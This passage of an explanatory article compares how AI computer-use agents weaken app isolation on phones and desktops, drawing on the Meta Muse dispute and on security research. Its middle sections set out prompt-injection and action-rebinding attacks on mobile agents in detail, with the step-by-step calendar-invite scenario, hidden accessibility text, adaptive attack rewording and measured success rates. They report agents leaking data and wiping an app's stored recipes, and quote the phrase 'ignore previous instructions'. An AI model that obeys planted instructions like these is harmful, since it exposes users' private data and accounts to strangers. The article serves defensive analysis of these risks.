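Reece, who develops the Mac app Micro.blog, tested the claim by having the app try to open the Messages database. macOS blocked the attempt, even though the app, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox. Reece then had the app try to read the file through Terminal. This triggered a prompt asking whether the app could control Terminal, which Reece thought Aten would have noticed.

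Jeff Johnson, another Mac developer, tried to reproduce the events in Aten's articles. He concluded that if Muse had uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point, and wrote, "There's no other plausible explanation." *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Johnson accused Aten of refusing to admit this even to himself.

In a follow-up article, Aten seems to suggest that he turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read his messages. Heer found this account confusing, but pointed out that it would indicate a security problem in macOS if correct.

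Tsai's *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* quotes an earlier report of a similar problem. A user who updated a Mac to macOS 14 found that apps could still read the Mail folder after losing Full Disk Access. The user reported this in September 2023, and Apple later closed the case because it couldn't identify a security issue. The report makes Aten's version somewhat more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it concerned another folder and a much older system.

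A simpler explanation may be that Muse copied the messages while it had access. Turning the permission off wouldn't delete the copy, so Muse could keep answering questions about old texts without any fault in macOS. Asking about new texts would be a better test, provided they hadn't appeared in a notification or on the screen.

Johnson's conclusion seems right about the database file, and Reece's test supports it. But Muse may not need Full Disk Access to get the text of messages, since in the Reuters tests it read Signal messages on a Mac through Accessibility and screenshots. Aten's claim was about an upload of the database, though, and scrolling through years of texts on screen would have been slow and conspicuous.

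A grant of Full Disk Access also doesn't settle whether Aten consented to the Messages Connector. He could have granted that access for some other purpose and still refused the Connector, as he says he did. macOS enforces Full Disk Access but not the Connector setting, which is inside Meta's product. Aten has a fair complaint against Meta if Muse turned the Connector on against his wishes, even if every check in macOS worked, but not if he turned it on himself and forgot.

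The available evidence isn't enough to decide between these. Tsai says one of the main faults of Full Disk Access is that there is no record of what an app has done. A log showing when Muse opened the database, and whether it had permission then, would have settled most of the questions within a day.

### Are the new limits worth the trouble?

Many Mac users dislike the changes. Pogorelec reports that early testers complained that the menu-bar indicator kept appearing and that they couldn't dismiss it, even for window-management tools they had long trusted. A Terminal command can hide it. The developer Peter Steinberger, quoted by Tsai, said that people had asked Apple for fewer alerts so that agents could work without constant supervision, and got "some new scary alerts" instead. He added that he couldn't let an agent build iPhone apps unattended even on a Mac with no data to protect.

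Steinberger has a good case. The warnings describe a danger to the owner's messages, photos and browsing, and a Mac set aside for an agent may contain none of these. A mode for such machines would remove the annoyance without reducing anyone's privacy much.

Others objected that Apple had misdescribed what Full Disk Access is for. Voorhees (2026) reports in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* that only a handful of the apps that had it on one MacBook Pro were backup programs. The rest included launchers, a football game, a news reader and some of Apple's own apps. Tsai uses Full Disk Access in all but one of his apps, because without it they would lose important features or become much harder to use. Voorhees still accepted that Apple's concern about agents was well-founded.

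Gruber argues for stricter controls. He thinks most of the roughly 150 million Mac users have little technical knowledge. Many learned from their iPhones that they can approve every request without serious harm, since an iPhone app can't read their email or encrypted messages whatever they agree to. On a Mac, the same habit can give an agent access to almost everything on the disk. These users then blame Apple when Muse reads their texts.

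Gruber had worried in October that Apple would go too far, but after seeing the beta he thought the changes gave users more control. Hackett called them "a solid balance". Experienced users can still grant full access, so they mostly lose a few minutes on each new app, though the indicator is a more lasting irritation.

It is harder to tell whether the warnings will work. A user who has decided to install an agent may click all the red buttons without reading them, as people do with other repeated prompts. The per-app choice is more likely to work because it is easier. Tsai found that the default button for Full Disk Access is "Choose Folders", so a user in a hurry is now more likely to end up granting limited access.

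### Does Apple favour Siri?

Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, notes that Apple's Siri AI has capabilities comparable to Full Disk Access but doesn't appear in that list in Settings or trigger the same warnings. Viticci was "somewhat sympathetic" to the argument that it suits Apple to discourage people from giving such access to Siri's competitors.

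Heer had raised the same worry in October. On macOS 27, Siri has access to an app unless the user excludes it, whereas other companies' agents start with no access and have to ask for it. Even a trustworthy agent would struggle to compete on those terms. Heer also suspects that the lack of competition is partly why Siri was so poor for a decade.

There are some good replies to this. Apple already controls the operating system that holds the data, so Mac users have to trust Apple anyway, while each outside agent adds another company to trust. Heer doesn't believe that protecting Siri was Apple's motive. Viticci thinks the limits could even help Siri's competitors, because people who distrust Meta or OpenAI may be willing to try their agents in one folder or one app. That depends on those companies making their agents work properly with limited access.

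However, none of these replies explains why the two kinds of assistant need such different treatment. A user can trust Apple to make the operating system without wanting its assistant to read every conversation, and a malicious email can mislead Siri much as it can another agent. Apple could answer most of the objection by listing Siri in the same settings, with the same choice of apps and the same indicator when it controls one. Users who trust Apple more could then approve everything for Siri and less for Muse.

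## When content in one app steers the agent into another

App isolation prevents an app with few permissions from making another app act, and this guarantee matters as much as the secrecy of files. A flashlight app can't send a text message, and neither can the advertiser whose banner it displays. A computer-use agent weakens this guarantee because it reads text in one app and then operates other apps with all the user's permissions. A malicious email that misleads the agent exploits this weakness.

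### How text turns into an action

Indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise today's calendar, and one entry is an invitation from a stranger. The invitation's description contains an instruction to forward the latest medical test results to a certain address.

1. The invitation arrives in the ordinary way, and the calendar app displays it correctly.
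2. The agent reads the screen, which puts the description into the model's context beside the user's request.
3. The model decides what to do next. Because its context doesn't reliably separate information from orders, it may treat both texts as part of the task.
4. If it does, the agent opens the health app, reads the results, switches to the email app and sends them.

The calendar app never contacted the health app, so Android had no request to block. The agent acted as a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of the stranger, who didn't need an app on the phone.

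Phones offer many such openings. *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (2025) points out that apps are full of advertisements, embedded web pages and other companies' code, and that notifications regularly bring in text from outside.

### Text from strangers

*Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can do only what any stranger can, such as publish a post, describe a product or send a message, and who can't alter an app, the operating system or the agent. The study appeared at MobiSys, a mobile-computing conference, in June 2026.

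Hostile text is rare in real apps, so the researchers built a tool that replaces text while the agent works. It changes only text that a stranger could have written, and the planted text averaged 10 tokens, roughly a short sentence. Across 122 tasks in 12 Android apps, they recorded whether the agent tapped a wrong spot chosen in advance or wrongly gave up. They tested six agents, most of them with two or three different models. On average, the planted text misled the agents in 42.0% of runs. The rate was lowest, at 8.8%, for UI-TARS-1.5, the only commercial agent tested, and reached 59.0% for two of the open-source set-ups.

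A wrong tap usually affects only one app, and app isolation doesn't restrict actions within a single app. In one run, however, the user had asked an agent to delete certain recipes from a recipe app, and the planted text described the task as infeasible. The agent concluded that the app was broken, went to Android's Settings and cleared all of the app's data, including every other recipe. Liu and colleagues present this as an extreme case. It still bypassed the protection of the app's stored data, because another ordinary app could not have erased those recipes directly.

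*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful outcomes more directly. Its benchmark has 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, and 76 of the tasks involve at least two apps. The researchers planted instructions in messages, web pages, social posts, stored records such as calendar entries, and replies from external tools. Afterwards they checked the phone's state, for example whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. A language model judged the ambiguous runs.

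An agent that gets lost before it reaches the planted text has not resisted anything. The researchers therefore left those runs out:

attack success rate = (attacks carried out fully or partly) ÷ (all tasks − tasks in which the agent never reached the text)

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives (76 + 11) ÷ (142 − 12), or 66.9%.

| Model | Tasks in which it never reached the text | Attack success rate | Resisted and finished the user's task |
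|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 32B | 36 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

The last two models were trained specifically to operate screens. Chen and colleagues attribute these models' lower rates largely to weak ability, not caution. That isn't obvious, because the formula already excludes the runs in which the models got lost. The explanation could still be right if the models also tried and failed to carry out some attacks after reading the text.

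Many of these tasks threaten the guarantee that data leaves an app only when the user agrees. When the agent emails a private file to an attacker, the email app treats the message as the user's own. Instructions in tool replies had the lowest success rate for every model. This is mildly encouraging for interfaces such as AppFunctions, which also return structured data, although the study didn't test them.

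### Text that only the agent notices

Someone watching the phone might spot a strange request in a calendar entry, but not if the text is visible only to the agent.

*Not an A11y* reports tests of two open-source agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on physical Android phones. The user gave the agent a harmless task, such as summarising a grocery list, but planted text told it to open Android's Settings, find the build number (which identifies the installed system version) and include it in its answer. The tests covered eight places where such text could appear in the phone's interface and apps, with five trials for each set-up. The table shows the attack's success rate in five of those places and the average across all eight.

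| Where the text was | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Accessibility tree only | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Grocery note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Pop-up from an app not in use | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Average of all eight places | 80% | 49% | 75% | 15% |

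The paper gives higher averages for MobileRun, 82.2% and 54.4%, because it includes a ninth attack, delivered through the framework's own guide to an app. That attack worked every time, but its text didn't come from the screen.

In the accessibility-tree test, an app showed ordinary content to the person and a different instruction to the agent. This bypassed the rule that one app can't operate another, because text from the first app sent the agent into Settings. The harm was small because a build number is not sensitive, and an attack counted as successful once the number appeared in the agent's own answer or logs, even if no attacker received it. Each Mobile-Use figure for a single place comes from only five trials.

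Giving the agent screenshots as well as the tree didn't reliably expose hidden text. With Gemma 4, screenshots reduced the success rate from 89% to 62% when MobileRun planned its steps in advance, but raised it from 85% to 90% when MobileRun acted directly.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks by a malicious app installed on the same phone as the agent's target apps. They ran them against five open-source frameworks that control a phone from a PC: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Some attacks put text that a person would overlook into the screenshot, while others intercepted what the agent typed or misused its connection to the PC. At least six of the seven attacks worked on each framework, and 31 of the 35 combinations succeeded.

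That summary makes the seven attacks sound more alike than they are. The test of nearly invisible text used a neutral sentence and counted a success if the model could read it. This shows that the text reaches the model, but not that an agent would obey an instruction delivered the same way. The attacks also need different permissions. The one that intercepts typed text needs none, while the others depend on the right to draw over other apps, access to shared storage, or an accessibility service.

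The most serious result came from combining several attacks. When a user asked AppAgent to send a message to Alice, a malicious app with overlay and storage permissions used the agent to run a harmless test command on the PC, where Android's sandbox does not apply.

Some of these flaws are ordinary programming mistakes. MobA avoided one attack on screenshots because it sends them straight to the PC without first saving them on the phone. Developers can copy that design without making the model better at recognising deception.

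### A tap that reaches the wrong app

An agent can make a sensible decision and still act in the wrong app if the screen changes before it taps. For example, if a phone call arrives during the several seconds the agent spends deciding to press a "Send" button, its tap can answer the call instead.

Qian and colleagues call the deliberate version of this "action rebinding". A malicious app changes what is on the screen between the agent's observation and its tap, so that the tap lands in a different app. They tested six open-source Android agents and reported timing for five. The average gap between observation and tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and task. A person also takes time to react, but usually keeps looking at the screen.

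The malicious app had none of the permissions Android classifies as dangerous. The researchers tried to make each agent perform 15 actions, such as sending a text message, installing an app or taking a photo. Every agent performed at least 10 of them, and two performed all 15. Attacks that needed only one misdirected tap always worked.

This is permission re-delegation through the touchscreen, and it defeats runtime permissions. An app without permission to send text messages caused the messaging app to send one, because the messaging app received what looked like a normal tap from its user.

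Unlike prompt injection, action rebinding does not require the agent to read a malicious instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious text would have little to detect. The app also went unflagged by all 67 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products.

Confirmation dialogs gave only partial protection. The agents declined the dialog in 59 of 60 trials when it had no apparent connection to the task, but accepted it in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first made it seem relevant. The paper's introduction describes this as an increase from 0% to 100%, which is true of only one agent, AutoGLM. Two others accepted it in 3 of 10 trials.

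Once the malicious app had opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often completed the remaining steps and switched on the app's accessibility service. The app would keep that access after the agent had finished. Android 17's Advanced Protection should prevent that particular outcome.

Some familiar safety measures made the problem worse. Extra thinking time widens the gap between reading the screen and tapping, and an agent restricted to certain apps returned to the malicious one more predictably when it ended up elsewhere. Checking which app is on the screen immediately before each tap would be a better remedy. This should shrink the gap from seconds to a fraction of a second, but wouldn't eliminate it unless the system tied the tap to the intended app.

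### Are newer models safer?

On a separate set of more than 3,000 single-step scenarios, Liu and colleagues found that planted text misled GPT-4o 53.9% of the time but GPT-5 only 17.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 was misled slightly less often than GPT-5. The problem may be diminishing as models improve.

*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt this. Its 83 tests in 12 apps compare fixed attack texts from earlier benchmarks with texts adapted to the agent. To adapt a text, the system first watches the agent perform the task normally, then chooses where to place the text and revises the wording after failed attempts, up to 15 attempts per task.

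| Attack text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a second model that locates buttons | GUI-Owl 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from earlier benchmarks | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| Adapted to the agent | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of the attack texts from earlier benchmarks, which included the one by Liu and colleagues, but had little resistance to an attacker who could keep trying. A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence of safety.

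The 85% success rate depends on repeated revision, so it is not the chance that one malicious message will work. The system needed about eight runs per task on average with Gemini, and its success rate fell to 28.5% without the revision. A stranger would rarely get eight attempts on the same victim, but an attacker who can obtain the same agent could refine the attack on it first.

Nearly half of the tests also used a fake dialog inside a tampered app, where pressing "Accept" counted as success even though it need not affect any other app. With malicious text alone, the adapted attacks still succeeded in 78.0% to 81.8% of runs.

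Tasks that crossed between apps were more vulnerable (89.4% to 92.2%) than tasks within one app (75.9% to 82.4%). Jin and colleagues suggest that frequent switching makes it harder for an agent to judge what it reads. The user may not notice an attack, because Gemini still completed 68.1% of the user tasks it could normally finish during attacks meant to steal data or cause an unauthorised action.

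Models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro are now available and may do better, but their developers would need to test them against adaptive attacks to show this.

### From the laboratory to people's phones

Most of this evidence comes from open-source agents. Zhang and colleagues excluded iPhones and assistants preinstalled by phone makers. An assistant built differently shouldn't have the same flaws in how it stores screenshots or passes text to the phone. But it is probably still prone to following planted instructions, because that tendency comes from the model, and commercial assistants use similar models.

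*From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025) describes tests of nine widely deployed phone agents. A wide range of attacks proved feasible in realistic settings, including misleading text in the interface and fake apps that the agent opened by mistake. UI-TARS-1.5's low rate of 8.8% in the tests by Liu and colleagues may be as fragile as Gemini's 6.8%, because those tests used fixed texts.

A finished product may also have protections that the benchmarks leave out. Chen and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no extra safety instructions in their main test, and they note that required confirmation or stricter permissions could change the results. Their rates are best read as measuring what happens when an agent's model is the user's only protection.

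All these percentages also apply only when the agent encounters an attack. If, for illustration, one task in 1,000 exposed the agent to hostile text and 40% of those attacks succeeded, one task in 2,500 would go wrong. Someone who gave the agent 10 tasks a day would suffer a successful attack every 250 days on average, which is a lot if the agent can reach a bank account. The true frequency of hostile text is unknown, and it would presumably rise if such attacks became profitable.

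### Defences with measured results

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to trust what it reads in apps. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of warning, then combined it with a scanner for planted instructions and a check before each action. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small model on examples of misleading text paired with the correct response.

| Defence | Model | Attack rate without it | Attack rate with it | Cost |
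|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Qwen3.5-397B | 51.6% | 37.0% | Tasks stalled after resisting rose from 2 to 20 |
| Warning | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9% | 41.5% | Stalled tasks rose from 5 to 19 |
| Warning, scanner and action check | Qwen3.5-397B | 51.6% | 35.7% | Stalled tasks rose from 2 to 24 |
| Training on misleading examples | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 74.6% | 30.6% | Success without an attack fell from 44.6% to 43.0% |

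The last row comes from a different benchmark, so its rates aren't comparable with the others. Its starting point is the same small model after training on ordinary examples. Planted text misled that model 61.5% of the time before any training, so teaching it to operate apps made it easier to mislead.

The scanner and action check improved on the warning by only 1.3 percentage points. According to Chen and colleagues, scanners catch blatant phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" but struggle with text that looks like a normal part of the app. A request to copy a colleague on an email may be malicious or routine, and the wording alone often doesn't show which.

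More elaborate reasoning didn't help either. Gemini 3 Flash had a higher attack success rate with its thinking mode on (57.9%) than off (51.2%), mainly because it partly carried out attacks it would otherwise have abandoned. A framework that added planning, memory and reflection to Qwen3.5 left its rate almost unchanged, at 52.3%.

Asking the user to confirm risky actions seems more promising, but the action itself should trigger the request, as in the access control that Gong and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the model decides when to ask, an attacker who controls what it sees can make a dangerous action look routine. Hiding sensitive values from the agent, as AOHP does, would also limit what a misled agent could reveal.

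*Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (2026) proposes a more radical redesign called Aura. A central agent with system privileges would divide the user's request among separate agents for individual apps, each with only the permissions its job requires. The agents would communicate through a structured interface, so they wouldn't need to read screens. This would restore the boundaries that are lost when a single agent works across apps in one running context, but the central agent would still have to decide what one app's agent may pass to another.

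## Phones compared with desktops

Aura would rebuild boundaries that phones had before agents arrived. Most of those boundaries never existed between ordinary desktop programs, so an agent on a laptop bypasses fewer guarantees than one on a phone, although it can sometimes do more damage.

### Programs that run as the user

Desktop security grew out of computers that several people shared. The operating system protects each user's files from other users, but gives each program the rights of the person who started it. On Unix, two processes with the same user ID have the same permissions, according to lecture slides from Columbia University.

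Suppose the owner of an Ubuntu laptop has user ID 1000. A health program, a chat program and a PDF converter all run under that ID. The health program saves its database with permission setting 600, which lets only the owner read and write the file. When the converter tries to open the database, the Linux kernel compares the converter's user ID with the file owner's, finds that both are 1000, and opens the file. Android's kernel makes the same comparison, but on the phone the health app and the agent had different IDs, so the kernel denied the agent access.

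Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that malicious desktop software often doesn't need to break a security boundary, because the user's own permissions are enough. Ransomware can encrypt every file the user can change, and other malware copies browser login tokens or cryptocurrency wallet keys.

Desktops have also given programs broad access to the screen. An ordinary Windows program can capture the display, read the text and buttons of most other programs, and send them clicks and keystrokes without asking the user. Windows integrity levels rank programs by trust and stop a program from sending input to a higher-ranked one, but most programs share the same middle rank. On Linux desktops that use the older X11 display system, any program on the display can generally watch the screen and type into other windows. Wayland, the successor to X11, prevents ordinary programs from doing this through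 the display system, and Wayland desktops usually ask the user before a program captures the screen. Macs also require the user's consent for screen capture, through the TCC permission system.

The Linux kernel documentation page *Yama* describes a weakness that lets a program read the memory of any other program the same user is running. An attacker who took over a chat program could use it to extract credentials from the browser. Yama, an optional part of the kernel, restricts this access.

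The PDF converter could therefore have copied the cardiology appointment and typed it into the chat program long before anyone built a computer-use agent.

This openness is also useful, since backup programs and desktop search depend on it. A poster on the security mailing list oss-sec complains that Android's isolation prevents users from having full access to their own device, because they can't install a file manager that opens every app's files.

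### Sandboxes for some desktop programs

People have long tried to separate a desktop user's programs. *WindowBox* (Balfanz and Simon, 2000) proposed dividing a Windows workstation into several desktops, each sealed off from the others, so that a dangerous program could damage only one. Later systems mostly put the boundary around individual apps. *App Store Sandboxing*, a design note for the popular Linux desktop GNOME, explains that the purpose has changed and that, on a computer with one user, the sandbox protects the user and their data from apps.

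Apple requires Mac App Store apps to run in a sandbox. Each sandboxed app has its own container and can open other files mainly when the user selects them. Developers who distribute outside the store can omit the sandbox, as Meta did with Muse.

Microsoft describes two trust levels for packaged Windows apps. A "full trust" app has the same permissions as a standard desktop program, and this is the default for programs that a developer converts from an older installer. An app in an AppContainer can reach only the resources it has been granted. AppContainers run at a low integrity level, which Microsoft says limits them to a subset of the file system and other resources. Microsoft (2023) previewed running ordinary desktop programs in AppContainers too, but Microsoft's *Windows apps* still lists this as a pre-release feature.

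On Linux, the packaging systems Flatpak and Snap can confine an app in a similar way, but how well this works depends on each package's permissions. A package with access to the user's whole home folder can read most of what an unconfined program could.

Most of these sandboxes restrict the app inside more than they protect its data from programs outside. If the chat program runs in an AppContainer and the PDF converter doesn't, the converter can usually open the chat program's files, even though the chat program can't open the converter's. Android mostly avoids this gap because every ordinary app runs in a sandbox.

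Microsoft is moving Windows closer to the phone model. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026), it announced prompts "just like on your smartphone" when apps try to use files, the camera or the microphone. Traditional desktop apps had shared a single permission switch for seven years. According to *Caméra, micro, position* (Bada, 2026), an experimental version of Windows had replaced that switch with a separate permission for each app by August. *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* (Huculak, 2026) reported on 30 October that a beta version had added separate camera, microphone and location controls for each desktop app.

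In the announcement, Microsoft promises more visibility into what AI agents do, but it doesn't mention a prompt for reading other programs' screens or sending them input. If Microsoft doesn't add such a prompt, a program without camera access could still operate one that has it.

Separate rules cover some agents' access to files. Mills (2026), in *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access*, reports that Windows 11 has required consent for each agent since December 2025. The consent covers six personal folders as a unit, and the agents work in an isolated "Agent Workspace", which is similar to WindowBox. These rules presumably apply to agents built for that workspace. A full-trust program that contains an agent should still have a desktop program's usual access.

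### Twelve attacks on four systems

The best early comparison of phones and desktops is the 2014 study by Jang and colleagues. They assumed that an attacker controlled one ordinary program with access to the system's accessibility functions, and examined whether that program could read other programs or send them input that passed for the user's.

The four systems differed in how they restricted access to accessibility functions. On Windows 8.1 and Ubuntu 13.10, any program could use them. Android 4.4 required the user to switch on a service first. iOS 6 had no public accessibility functions for controlling other apps, but it had private ones that could send touches. Apple's App Store rules banned apps from using private functions, though an app that used some had already passed review.

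| System | What the attacker did | Defence that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 8.1 | Played synthetic speech to Windows Speech Recognition, which opened an administrator's command prompt | User Account Control (UAC), which asks before a program gets administrator rights |
| Windows 8.1 | Clicked "Continue" in the file manager's own warning, then planted a file for an administrator-level program to load | UAC |
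| Windows 8.1 | Clicked the eye icon in a password field and took a screenshot | Password masking |
| Ubuntu 13.10 | Operated other programs, including ones with administrator rights | Separation by user ID, and Yama |
| Ubuntu 13.10 | Copied a hidden administrator password to the clipboard | Password masking |
| iOS 6 | Gave Siri commands on a locked phone | Passcode lock |
| iOS 6 | Sent touches to other apps | App sandbox |
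| iOS 6 | Pressed "Send" in the system's confirmation window for email | User confirmation |
| iOS 6 | Captured each newly typed character of a passcode or password, then entered it later | Lock screen and App Store password |
| Android 4.4 | Recorded the owner's "OK Google Now" and played it back | Voice authentication on the Moto X phone |
| Android 4.4 | Operated other apps and changed settings through an accessibility service | App sandbox and permissions |
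| Android 4.4 | Turned on spoken passwords and registered itself as the program that speaks them | Password masking |

Some of these attacks were demonstrated more fully than others. Jang and colleagues built working malware for all three Windows attacks. On the other systems, they tested control of apps mainly by checking that sample code could press buttons and fill in text. The Siri attack was already public and required physical access to the phone.

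Most of the attacks worked because the systems' buttons and text fields handled accessibility requests in the same way as physical input. They were designed this way so that every app would work for disabled people without extra work by developers. On Android, for example, a finger tap and a request from an accessibility service triggered the same function in a button. None of the four systems gave apps a precise way to tell software input from a person's.

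An attack through the screen is easier to notice than one that copies files, but malware can wait until the keyboard and mouse have been idle for a while, or blank the display while it works. In tests, a program could still operate a window that was almost entirely off the screen.

### What has changed since 2014

Apple's fix was the most thorough. Jang and colleagues told the company in May 2013 about the private functions for sending touches and taking screenshots, and by August Apple had removed these weaknesses from iOS 7. Three of the four iOS attacks depended on them. The fourth used a Siri weakness that was still present in iOS 7, according to reports the study cites.

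On Android, an accessibility service can still operate other apps once the user agrees. Google has narrowed this access with sensitive views, which resemble one of the study's recommendations. Jang and colleagues wanted to let developers mark any button or text field with a rule for assistive software, much as they could already mark a password field. Android's accessibility switch still covers both reading and controlling apps, although the study also recommended separate permissions for each, because a screen reader that only speaks text doesn't need to press anything.

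Desktops have changed less than phones. Windows programs with the same integrity level can still control one another. Microsoft has replaced Windows Speech Recognition with the newer Voice Access, but that alone doesn't show that attacks using synthetic speech no longer work. On Linux, Wayland blocks attacks through the display system, but the Ubuntu attacks used the separate accessibility interface, which programs outside a sandbox can generally still reach.

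Apple could remove its functions because outside developers weren't supposed to use them. Microsoft can't do the same without breaking screen readers, automation tools and many other programs that rely on the open design.

### Which guarantees existed before agents

The table shows what each system offered ordinary apps by October 2024, when Anthropic released its computer-use tool. It excludes built-in assistants.

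| Guarantee | Android | iOS | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other apps can't open an app's private files | Yes | Yes | Partly, with a prompt since 2023 | Only against apps in AppContainers | Only against confined apps |
| Each app must ask for the camera or location | Yes | Yes | Yes | Packaged apps, mostly | Some confined apps |
| An app's data reaches another app only if both developers allow it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
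| Background apps can't freely read the clipboard | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly, under Wayland |
| Apps need consent to read other apps' screens | Yes | Yes, and they get only images | Yes | No | For screenshots, under Wayland |
| Apps can't control other apps without consent | Yes | Yes, and consent can't unlock it | Yes | No, except at a higher integrity level | Partly, under Wayland |
| An app can keep its window out of screenshots | Yes | Only by a workaround | Not reliably | Yes | No |
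| Password fields hide their text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Macs are closer to phones than to Windows, at least in how they protect the screen. A Windows program could read or control most others without asking permission, so users got no prompt where they could refuse.

### What the agent adds

On a phone, an agent bypasses working barriers between apps, as it did when it carried the appointment from the health app to the chat app. On the Ubuntu laptop, the PDF converter could already open the health program's database. If the chat messages were in an unencrypted file, the converter could also copy the whole history almost at once, while an agent would take hours to scroll through it.

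But much of what people see on a computer isn't stored in its files. A bank statement, a patient portal or a work inbox may exist only on a server and on the screen. To get this data without using the screen, a malicious program would typically steal the browser's cookies, small pieces of data that keep the user signed in.

Browser makers have made this theft harder. Google (2024) explains that the Windows encryption Chrome had relied on protects cookies from other users of the computer, but not from malware that runs as the logged-in user. Chrome 127 introduced app-bound encryption, in which a service with system privileges records Chrome's identity in the encrypted data and decrypts it only for Chrome. Malware then has to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome, and antivirus software is more likely to detect either.

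An agent bypasses Chrome's app-bound encryption by opening the browser window, where the user is already signed in. Chrome then decrypts its own cookies as designed. This is the desktop case that most resembles the phone, because app-bound encryption protects one app's data from other programs but doesn't cover the screen.

In principle, older malware could also have clicked through a signed-in browser, but it needed instructions for each site, and Jang and colleagues noted that fixed screen positions stop working when a window moves or changes size. An AI agent can find the balance on a bank page it has never seen and identify which of 300 emails mentions a diagnosis.

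An agent can also be misled by what it reads, which matters more on a desktop than the list of permissions suggests. An honestly written agent with access to every file may follow instructions from a stranger's web page, whereas an honestly written PDF converter with the same access does no harm. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, describe how an agent can download, save and run a script through a series of steps that each look harmless. Websites and other services can't reliably tell the agent's actions from the user's, so the records may show only a normal session.

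The study by Jones and colleagues focused on OpenAI's Operator, which used a browser on OpenAI's servers, so code that ran there reached a container rather than the user's files. On a laptop, a downloaded script would normally run with all the user's permissions. On a phone, a newly installed app would start inside its own sandbox, though an agent that could tap the right buttons might grant it more access.

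### Do phones lose the most?

Turning on an agent weakens app isolation more on phones than on desktops. Nearly every guarantee in the table worked on Android before the user turned on an agent, and several of them no longer keep data or actions separate afterwards. Windows had few of these guarantees even without an agent.

A phone running an agent with screen access still isolates its other apps from one another, so it isn't necessarily a more dangerous place to run an agent than a desktop. Suppose a phone and a Windows laptop each have 40 apps, one of which is an agent with access to the screen. On the phone, the agent, which the user chose, can read most of what the other 39 apps display, but those 39 still can't read one another. On the laptop, most of the 40 apps can read one another's files and screens with or without the agent.

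A malicious app can sometimes use the agent's access, as in the attacks where an agent's tap landed in the wrong app. The 39 apps are therefore less confined than they were, but they still have to find a running agent and trick it, whereas a malicious Windows program can take the screenshot directly.

### Are phones safer because they restrict the screen?

The other claim is that phones remain safer because they control who may read the screen. The Reuters tests of Muse offer some support, since the agent retrieved Signal messages on a Mac and an Android phone but not on an iPhone. The iPhone is the strongest case because it has no screen-reading permission that a user could be persuaded to grant. Android does, and the makers of RatHat depend on persuading users to grant it.

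Once the user has given an agent full access, the restriction offers little further protection. A screenshot of a bank balance shows the same number on either device. Full access can be riskier on a phone because banks send login codes there, partly so that someone who controls the customer's laptop can't sign in alone. An agent on the phone may be able to open the banking app and read the code too, while an agent on the laptop usually can't read the code unless the user's text messages also appear there.

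The second claim therefore holds for people who haven't installed an agent and for iPhone owners whose agent is an ordinary app. It is much weaker for Android users who have switched on the accessibility service.

Separation between user accounts is an old desktop guarantee that still works against agents. If a user runs the agent in a second account, the agent's screen doesn't show the main account's windows, and the kernel blocks it from opening any of the main account's files that are closed to other users. Android can separate users in a similar way on phones that support it. However, the agent starts without the owner's files and signed-in websites, and each one the owner adds makes the agent more useful but also gives it more to leak.
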